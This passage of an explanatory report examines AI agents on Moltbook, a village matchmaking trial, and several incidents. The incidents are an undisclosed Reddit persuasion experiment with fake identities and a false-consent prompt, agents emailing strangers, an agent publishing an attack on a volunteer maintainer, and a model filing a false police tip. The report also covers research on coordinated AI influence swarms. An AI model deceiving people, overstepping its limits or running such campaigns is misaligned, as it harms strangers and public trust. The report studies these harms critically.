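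Agents on Moltbook differ most clearly from people in how they upvote posts. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments as another has, on average, about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues found that downvotes, the author's standing and controversial subjects did not explain the difference, and they leave the cause open. Upvoting may take people much less effort than commenting, while for an agent the two take about the same effort.

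Conversations on Moltbook also widen more than they deepen as they grow. A discussion with ten times as many comments is nearly 13 times as wide but only about 1.3 times as deep. The longest chain of replies is typically just three comments, and agents mostly answer the original post, seldom one another. However, the figures for depth and timing leave out posts with 100 or more comments. These are only 0.5 per cent of posts but have about 62 per cent of all comments, so the biggest discussions may look different.

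Moltbook's similarities to human networks are weaker evidence than they seem. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the first three and a half days, points out that very unequal participation and short paths between accounts can arise in many kinds of networks. It finds Moltbook more distinctive for its shallow conversations, lack of reciprocity, repeated text and agents' habit of writing about "my human". *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the amount of interaction was normal for a network of its size, but that Moltbook was consistently at the extremes of the human range on measures of how the connections were arranged, such as clustering.

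### How much of Moltbook was people?

Within days of Moltbook's launch, its agents seemed to have declared themselves conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to determine which agents had acted on their own.

Li used the timing of posts to judge whether agents were acting autonomously or under human influence. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to look at the site and decide whether to post. An owner can also tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes its posting less regular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give a score well above 1. Li took a score below 0.5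 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence.

By this measure, 15.3 per cent of agents were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were influenced by people and the rest were unclear. The percentages cover only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, out of 55,932 in the data. Li also traced six viral episodes to their origins, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one followed from the site's design, and one was mixed.

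The timing of posts is a rough guide to whether a person is directing an agent. A person can write posts and have a script publish them every four hours, while an autonomous agent may post irregularly because its server keeps failing. Li mainly checked the timing measure using a 44-hour shutdown at the start of February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were operating them.

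But the shutdown could have made agents look irregular. An agent that posted every four hours for two days before it and two days after would score about 1.5 if the calculation included the long gap. Li's 36.9 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8 per cent in the main results. Promotional wording and the owners' Twitter profiles showed no relationship with timing either. Li interprets this as a sign that the wording and profiles reflect other kinds of human influence, but it also means that they do not support the timing method.

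Other evidence of human involvement doesn't depend on the scores. Four accounts that posted within fractions of a second of one another wrote 32 per cent of all the comments in Li's data, until the site intervened and their share fell to 0.5 per cent. Li also cites an investigator who found that several famous screenshots were tied to marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. People were clearly behind much of what made Moltbook famous, but the exact share is uncertain, especially for later months, because Li's data cover only two weeks and contain about a twentieth as many posts as De Marzo and colleagues collected.

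### What the database revealed

The shutdown followed a security failure that Wiz, the company that discovered it, describes in *Hacking Moltbook*. Anyone on the internet could read and alter the site's database, which held 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and access keys for 1.5 million agents. An outsider could use a key to post as someone else's agent.

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that Moltbook couldn't check whether an agent "was actually AI or just a human with a script". People could therefore pose as agents, the reverse of the usual problem on social networks, where machines pose as people.

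The technology site Neowin reported that the exposed material included 4,060 private conversations, some containing owners' keys for OpenAI's services. A thief could have used those keys at the owners' expense. Wiz's researchers could still change posts after a first attempted fix.

Matt Schlicht, the head of Octane AI, created Moltbook. Meta acquired it in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites.

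### A village with 239 go-betweens

Moltbook's agents mostly addressed one another, whereas agents in a June 2026 experiment introduced their owners to each other. The experiment took place at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary community in Healdsburg, northern California, for people interested in technology, science, art and policy. In its announcement, Edge Esmeralda (2026) expected more than 500 people over the month, with about 150 on site at any one time, and offered everyone an agent. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the organisers' account, gives the final number of agents as 239.

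Residents talked to their agents through Telegram. An agent could search the village calendar, sign its owner up for events and negotiate with other agents. Residents also told their agents what they wanted, such as a business partner, a new home for a large dog or someone who shared their research interests. A service called Index Network compared residents' wishes and profiles and found 9,688 possible connections. After negotiations between the agents, it proposed 572 introductions, and both people accepted 147 of them.

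The agents held 11,593 negotiations, 82 per cent of which ended within two exchanges. When an introduction went ahead, the agents had typically agreed to it in about five seconds, while a median of 20 hours passed between the discovery of a match and both people saying yes. About 20 residents wrote rules for how their agents should negotiate, without anyone suggesting it.

虎嗅网's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese report on the experiment, counts 147 meetings in person. Cosmos Institute claims only that the people in these 147 cases began chatting. Some did meet, including one resident who approached another and said "my Hermes said I should talk to you", referring to the software behind the agents. But there was no similar village without agents, so it's impossible to say how many of these people would have met anyway over dinner. The organisers hope to compare activities led by people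 with activities led by agents next time.

Agents also made things up about their owners. One early tester praised the setup, then noticed that the agent's summary included personal details from no known source. Other agents credited their owners with ideas the owners had never had. The organisers give no figure for how often this happened. Such errors are more serious here than in an ordinary chatbot because an agent describes its owner to other agents, and a stranger may agree to an introduction based on that description.

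Even accurate agents caused trouble collectively. They used up the credits that paid for everyone's language models and added to a social calendar that was already too full. After a single talk, one resident heard from four or five people who wanted to meet, and found that arranging the meetings had become a chore.

The residents later let agents spend money. They created 82 AI representatives, called Sims, each with its own values and speaking style. Over ten rounds, the Sims evaluated 35 proposals, and a program turned their judgements into grants totalling $10,000, for purposes ranging from printer filament to a study of trauma. The owners did not confirm the final allocation before it was recorded. One owner thought their Sim had voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote. Two comments are too few to judge the Sims' accuracy, and Peng and colleagues' tests of AI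 copies of real people suggest that agents can easily misjudge their owners on new questions.

### What volunteers may not expect

The residents had chosen to use an agent, and Donkers and Ziegler's participants had agreed to join a study. Such consent addresses some risks better than others.

Distress was probably a minor risk in Donkers and Ziegler's experiment, which lasted ten minutes and concerned a subject on which few people have fixed views. An ethics committee had reviewed it, and participants could leave at any time. A month in a simulation like the Voat forum would expose volunteers to real insults, because its realism depends partly on an uncensored base model and prompts that invite provocation. Deliberate Lab offers some protection, since participants can call for help and the researcher can watch a session live and pause an agent. However, a researcher running dozens of groups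 at once can't watch them all.

Deception is harder to avoid, because people may behave differently if they know which accounts are agents. The instructions that Donkers and Ziegler quote call their site "a social media platform". The researchers included disclaimers about the experimental setting and fully explained the agents in a debriefing. This seems a reasonable compromise for a short study if volunteers know beforehand that some accounts may be artificial. Debriefing can correct a false belief about who wrote a post, but it may not reverse the post's influence. Still, these volunteers could ask questions and withdraw, unlike people who don't know they are in an experiment.

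There is little evidence so far about whether people become attached to their agents. One village resident wrote "I kinda love my SimAgent", and another claimed to be "completely addicted" to asking the bot instead of reading instructions. Both remarks are light-hearted, and neither suggests dependence. But the organisers wanted people to feel that the agent was theirs, and hoped that growing trust would lead them to share more. In a longer study, researchers should tell volunteers at the start when the agent will disappear and what will happen to its memory.

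Leaked data is the best-documented risk and the one volunteers are least able to judge. Deliberate Lab limits the damage by letting people take part without an account, keeping their private identifiers separate from the names others see, and deleting experiment data after six months. Other systems require more care from their operators. YSocial's public guide, for example, prints a default administrator email address and password, so if a research team opened its site to volunteers without changing them, anyone who had read the guide could get into the administrator's panel.

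The village agents handled far more personal material than a ten-minute experiment would. In the second week, the organisers encouraged residents to ask their usual chatbot for a summary of the information it had about them, remove anything private and give the rest to their village agent. About 4 per cent of the wishes that residents shared touched on sensitive subjects such as grief or identity, for which Index Network offered an incognito mode. 虎嗅网 reports that an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging discussions from the agents' public forum, including details of the people involved, and distributing them for profit. Other agents objected. Residents could edit what they shared about themselves, but years of conversations with a chatbot are also likely to contain details about friends, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part.

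## What happened when agents approached people who had not agreed to it?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed agents to argue with people on Reddit who did not know they were in an experiment, and counted how often the agents changed someone's mind. Since then, agents have contacted strangers whom nobody had planned to study. In December 2025 agents sent hundreds of emails to programmers, in February 2026 one published an attack on a volunteer, and in July 2026 another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

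### A secret experiment on a debating forum

The Zurich team chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards its author a point called a delta. The draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), presents this setting as a more natural test of persuasion than earlier studies, many of which paid participants who knew researchers were watching them.

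The team's software first filtered out posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

- **Generic.** The language models received only the post.
- **Personalised.** They also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
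- **Community-aligned.** A version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas in the past, wrote the reply.

The generic and personalised replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The winning reply went up after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes and never less than ten, presumably so that its speed would not reveal that it was automated.

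The accounts left more than 1,700 comments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. In some, the agent claimed a personal history relevant to the argument. One account posed as a male rape victim and played down the trauma of the assault. Another posed as a domestic violence counsellor who thought women "sheltered by overprotective parents" were the most vulnerable. A third posed as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

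404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt for inferring users' traits from clues such as regional slang, local sports teams and memories of a first job. In it, the researchers told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. No user had consented to this. The researchers may have included the false statement to stop the model from refusing, which would mean they had foreseen the objection.

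### Did the agents out-argue people?

The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that nobody had later deleted.

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Agents, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Agents, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Other users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Personalisation, the most intrusive part of the experiment, had no detectable benefit. If the three conditions were equal in size, each had about 160 posts, and personalised replies won about two more deltas than generic ones. Imitating the forum's successful comments seems to have made the agents less persuasive, although that condition also used only one base model.

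The comparison with people is less reliable, because the experiment had no condition in which a person wrote the reply. The figure for other users covers all direct replies to posts, including any written hastily, while each agent's reply was chosen as the best of 16. A comparison in the draft with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year partly addresses this. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99 per cent of those users.

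Leaving out the deleted posts is another weakness. It would have inflated the agents' success rate if people were more likely to delete a post when nobody had persuaded them. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even if none of the 583 deleted posts had led to a delta, the agents' overall rate would have been about 6.6 per cent, more than twice the rate for other users.

The effect of the invented identities is harder to allow for. An agent that falsely claims to have survived a rape offers evidence that an honest opponent cannot. The draft does not mention these identities or compare the comments that used them with the rest, so nobody can tell how much of the agents' success came from lies rather than good arguments.

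The agents may also have been arguing with other bots. The draft describes no check that the posters or the "other users" were human. The forum bans AI-generated comments, but the ban is probably poor evidence that users were human, because according to the draft they never suspected that AI had written the team's comments. If other people were also running undisclosed agents, language models may have awarded some of the deltas, and the debates about Theseus's ship showed that they can be easy to persuade. Spam accounts among the other users would also have lowered the figure that the researchers treated as human performance. No one can correct for either problem without an estimate of how many such accounts there were.

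### The ethics review and the complaint

The draft says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university's account, reported in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, is more complicated. In April 2024 the committee received an application for a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. Only one of the project's four studies involved agents in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

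The committee had identified the main problems a year before they became public, but it could not make anyone fix them. The university says that the committee's recommendations are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The team broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and did not tell participants about the experiment while it was running.

The researchers eventually told the forum's moderators about the experiment. The moderators informed the community on 26 April 2025, filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication. In its reply, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university called the risks "minimal" and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It had investigated and given the principal investigator a formal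 warning.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the experiment was "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers then decided not to publish, permanently stopped using the data and apologised to the forum's users. The university promised a stricter review process in which its committee would consult online communities before researchers experimented on them.

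Neither the researchers nor the university disclosed who had run the study. The university cited privacy, and naming the researchers might well have exposed them to abuse. But privacy is an awkward reason to give, because the team had inferred strangers' ethnicity and politics from their old posts.

### Could the experiment be justified?

The researchers argued that they could not have run the study if they had disclosed the agents, and that people come to this forum to hear arguments against their views. They said they had read every comment before it appeared. They also argued that society needed the answer, and Notebookcheck quotes them as calling the lack of field experiments "an unacceptable gap in the body of knowledge".

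The researchers were probably right that people would have reacted differently to comments labelled as AI. But they could have asked the moderators beforehand or, much as controlled persuasion trials do, recruited volunteers willing to debate accounts that might be human or artificial. The moderators had already helped more than a dozen research teams, and they pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. Testing on an archive cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind, but it avoids deceiving anyone.

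Some of the harm was to the forum as a whole, which a review would miss if it considered only the risk of upsetting each participant. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Gilbert also wrote *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* with Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias, a statement for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research that calls the experiment unethical without qualification.

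### Hundreds of thank-you emails

Early on Christmas Day 2025, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, to thank him for decades of work on software. Pike was furious, partly about the resources that AI consumes. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) quotes his public response, in which he wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

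The email came from AI Village, a project run by the non-profit organisation Sage. It gives agents computers, a group chat and an open-ended goal, and lets the public watch them. When the project started in April 2025, the goal was to raise money for charity. On Christmas Day, the goal was to do "random acts of kindness".

It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes the project's own summary of what followed. The agents took the goal to mean sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". After Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, complained, the agents switched to designing an opt-in scheme. According to *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment*, one of Pike's followers noticed that the same agent had also written to William Kahan, a 92-year-old winner of the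 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness* quotes a reply from Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, who acknowledged that Pike had "a strong negative experience" but defended the project as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. That is reasonable to study, but it doesn't explain why the agents had to email real people. The organisers could have learned how the agents interpreted "kindness" from emails that were never delivered.

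Unlike the Zurich accounts, this agent disclosed that it was an AI by using the model's name as the sender of the email. Pike knew what he was reading, but he had no say in whether he received it.

In the 1980s, Pike had himself designed a program that posted to a discussion group for single people under the name Mark V. Shaney, as Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* recalls. The program generated text from other people's posts, using a much simpler statistical method than a language model's, and many readers thought a real person was writing. However, it was one odd account in a public group, and it did not write to people individually.

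### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, as a volunteer. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change to make the code faster. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the volunteers had reserved this task for human contributors at a time when they were receiving large amounts of AI-generated code. Shambaugh saw that the account belonged to an agent and closed the request.

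The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published, which attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice. Willison (2026) notes that the agent appeared to run on OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents. Shambaugh described the post as an attempt to damage his reputation. In a passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, he expected that a person who found the post would be confused but would probably ask him about it or look up the original exchange. He was less sure what another agent would do with it. An employer who used an agent to check job applicants, for instance, might never learn that the accusation began with a rejected piece of code.

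The attack led to a second set of false statements when the technology site Ars Technica published an article about it containing quotations Shambaugh had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the journalists had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it invented some because his blog blocks AI programs. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

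The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account, copied on Longterm Wiki, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

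These precautions protected the operator but not the people the agent dealt with. The arrangement also made it less likely that any of the companies would notice a problem. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

Willison thought the agent was fairly autonomous, but this is hard to confirm. Outsiders can't easily check an anonymous operator's story, and people turned out to be behind much of what Moltbook's agents seemed to do by themselves. Whether the agent acted on its own may not matter much for Shambaugh. If the operator suggested the attack, the agent made it quicker to carry out. If not, the operator had given an agent the means to publish accusations about real people and wasn't supervising it closely enough to stop the attack.

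### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic was running an exercise in which the model thought up and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

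ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model had been told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything "destructive". The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A false witness statement in a murder case is arguably destructive, but the instructions left that judgement to the model.

The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, two days before publishing a report. The police, who had not known about the tip until then, called the delay "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

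The tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), sorts them into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. The report says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems accurate for the Philadelphia tip, though in large part because of a spam filter.

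Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it reported to what it calls persistence, in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The false tip does not fit this explanation well, because no restriction blocked the model and it did roughly what it had been asked to do. The mistake was treating a live police form as practice material. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but in this case a clearer instruction or a copy of the web page would have been a more direct fix.

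### What the cases have in common

The Zurich team deceived people deliberately, while the other three cases look more like carelessness. The practical arrangements were nevertheless similar.

| | Access to the public | Task | Check before sending | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment | Reddit accounts | Change people's views | A researcher read every comment | The researchers told the moderators |
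| AI Village | Email | Random acts of kindness | Apparently none | Recipients complained |
| Attack on Shambaugh | GitHub account and blog | Contribute to scientific software | Apparently none | The agent sent a link to the post |
| Philadelphia tip | Live web pages | Make up and carry out example tasks | Apparently none | Anthropic found it 72 days later |

All the agents had live accounts or internet access, although not every project needed them. Anthropic could have tested the same skills on saved web pages, and AI Village could have held its emails back. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that after its review, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Agents in a simulator such as YSocial normally write only to the simulator's own server, so a bad post stays there.

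The tasks also encouraged agents to contact people. An act of kindness needs a recipient, and email was an easy way to reach one. Sending a tip is the obvious example task on a page that exists to collect tips. Offering code to matplotlib meant asking a volunteer to review it. None of these goals included sparing strangers' time, and an agent loses nothing by using it. An agent can write hundreds of emails in a day, but each one takes a person's attention. The tasks do not explain all of the agents' behavior, though, since attacking a maintainer did nothing to get the code accepted.

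Human approval would probably have stopped the false tip, because any reviewer would have known that the model had seen nobody near the scene. It might also have stopped the emails, if only because approving hundreds of them would have given the organisers time to wonder whether people wanted them. But approval is a weak safeguard when the reviewer wants the message to succeed. The Zurich researchers checked every comment for harm and still let their agents pose as a rape victim, so they evidently did not count a false identity as harm.

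Pike and Shambaugh knew almost at once that they were dealing with agents and could complain in public, but the forum's users and the Philadelphia police found out only when the people responsible told them. Automatic filters did better than people in both of those cases. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, which repeats 404 Media's reporting, says that Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts the Zurich team had created. But the filters missed the other 13 and treated the 21 as ordinary spam, so neither the moderators nor the people who had argued with the accounts learned that an experiment was under way.

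The Philadelphia police have not explained why their website marked the tip as spam, so it is unclear whether the site would catch a similar message. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. If the message had reached a detective, the police could have spent nearly three months looking for a witness who did not exist.

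## Could groups of agents be used to sway the public?

Most of the agents in the previous section acted alone, and only the Zurich team set out to change opinions. A propagandist could run hundreds of agents together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns that such groups could distort public debate far more effectively than earlier networks of fake accounts. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adjust to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

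Older fake accounts tend to repeat a script, which makes them fairly easy to spot. Agents could join separate communities, pick up each one's slang and concerns, and stay for months. They could try many versions of a message on real users and keep the ones that work. People in unconnected groups would see apparently ordinary members reaching the same conclusion, and some would adopt it because people are influenced by what their peers seem to think.

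A false consensus also makes majority opinion unreliable as evidence. Suppose nine people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 73 per cent of the time. If one operator controls five of the nine accounts, that operator decides the majority answer.

Schroeder and Cha's team present these harms as conditional. The argument depends on agents being persuasive, gaining something from working together, and escaping detection. The evidence for these three steps varies a good deal.

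### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials of persuasion. In these, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, those who talked to a model ended up 9.4 points closer to its position than a control group.

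A 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by nearly 3 points more than the message did.

| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably similar in size to the old one | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (freely downloadable models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
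| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The last row counts against the fear of finely targeted propaganda, as does the Zurich experiment, where personalisation had no detectable benefit. It doesn't settle whether agents gain by fitting into a community, which involves sounding like a member and being known there. The participants in these trials had no earlier relationship with the model.

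Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of the claims it produced were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

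*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on newer trials that compared AI with human persuaders, including experts, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI beat randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. After the debaters were coached with the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points.

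The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

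A swarm agent posing as an ordinary user has to write like one. It can't send 300 words in under a second without arousing suspicion, so it would probably lose the advantage it had over experts. Even so, an operator would have the equivalent of a coached champion debater in every conversation, at very little expense.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 trials, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In the 2026 study, among people who answered again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

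Behaviour changed in a similar way. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. When participants were offered a new choice about four and a half months later, neither group showed a detectable difference from the control group. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable immediate effects on political behaviour.

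A swarm could counter this decay by repeating its messages, which is why lasting identities matter to the argument. However, none of these trials tested whether months of contact with the same agent make a change of opinion last. Persuasion was also easier in the trials than it would be on social media. Conversations in the first three 2026 studies typically lasted 14 minutes and involved paid volunteers, whereas social media users can scroll past a fake account.

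Other forms of persuasion may work as well with less effort from the audience. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, so anyone who has a good advertisement and can afford to show it already has a comparable tool.

### Do many accounts beat one?

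Agents can easily work as a team. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), published by USC Viterbi and the USC Information Sciences Institute, describes a simulated version of X with 40 ordinary agents and 10 assigned to promote a fictitious candidate. In the first condition, the 10 agents were told only the goal. In the second, they were also told who their teammates were, and in the third, they held strategy meetings and voted on a plan. Telling them who their teammates were was enough to make them repeat the same points and boost one another's posts, almost as closely coordinated as when they planned together. The results were similar with 500 agents. An operator might therefore need to give very few orders, though coordinated posting doesn't by itself show that anyone was persuaded.

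In their June 2026 study of manipulation, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues placed two, four or six manipulators in simulated networks based on Twitter and Reddit to see how they affected opinions. The manipulators posted often and argued for one extreme or the other, and polarisation rose further as their number increased. Manipulators who never changed their minds had much more effect than those who could be persuaded.

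Part of that increase comes from how the researchers measured polarisation. They used the variance of all opinions, including the manipulators' own. In an imaginary network of 100 agents who all hold a neutral opinion of 0, fixing three at −1 and three at 1 raises the variance from 0 to 0.06 before any agent has influenced another. This can't explain why polarisation continued to grow during the runs, so the manipulators probably did influence other agents. But they pushed those agents further in directions they already leaned, which is easier than bringing a whole population round to one view.

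The team also tried several defences:

- Moderators who always argued for a neutral position generally reduced polarisation.
- Contrarian moderators, who opposed the dominant view around them, tended to do better during an attack but could make matters worse when there was none.
- Making every agent more active helped by drowning out the manipulators.
- Showing agents neutral material or a wider range of posts, adding connections between strangers and filtering extreme posts all had some benefit.

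In general, none of them brought polarisation back to its level without manipulators.

Neither study separates the number of accounts from the number of messages. Ten accounts usually reach more people than one, so a campaign may succeed because of its reach rather than because its messages seem to come from different people. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, held exposure constant. In their August 2026 experiment, 12 agents discussed a question of platform policy for six rounds. After the first round, each agent's feed contained four ordinary posts and one from the attacker. The attacker's posts came either from a single account or from four accounts that made the same argument in different words.

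The four accounts had no reliable advantage over the single account. On a scale from −3 to 3, they moved agents 0.057 points further with four smaller base models and 0.040 points less with three larger ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. The experiment had 448 runs, and the researchers chose their main test in advance, which makes this result more trustworthy than most in the field.

The experiment does not rule out the effect that worries Schroeder and Cha's team. Each agent saw only one hostile post at a time, always outnumbered four to one, so no feed suggested that most people agreed with the attacker. A direct test would show some agents five posts by one account and others five posts by five different accounts. It would also need human participants, since agents may not respond to a crowd as people do. The experiment does show that the number of accounts is a poor measure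 of a campaign's strength if their reach is unknown.

### Campaigns outside the laboratory

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of risks in Africa that shares some authors with the *Science* article, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They propose a ladder with four levels:

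1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of artificial personas.
3. Agents adapt messages and targets with less supervision.
4. Agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves.

Most documented cases seem to belong on the lower two levels. The Africa study cites a state-backed campaign whose output of articles rose when it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to manage more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X, and to decide when each should like, share or comment. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Contact is also a weak measure of influence, because it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

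The *Science* article's evidence on measured effects on opinion comes from Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose staff ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to these accounts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and Cha's team argue that AI removes some of that operation's limits, such as labour costs and slow revision. But AI would not obviously spread the exposure across more users, since that depends on whom people follow and what recommenders show them.

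Some operations may target the software that collects training text for language models rather than people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network is probably one of them. It copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. If the articles end up in training data, a chatbot could repeat the operator's claims to people who have never seen the websites. The Africa study cites experiments in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made language models more favourable to China's leaders and institutions.

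Reach also depends on who is online. In 2025, only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. This limits a swarm's direct audience, but journalists, politicians and teachers are over-represented among internet users and can spread a false consensus through radio and conversation. Language models are weaker in many African languages, which makes convincing personas harder to create and also weakens the software meant to detect them. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues therefore expect campaigns that combine local people with AI to come before autonomous ones.

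### Looking for known culprits on Telegram

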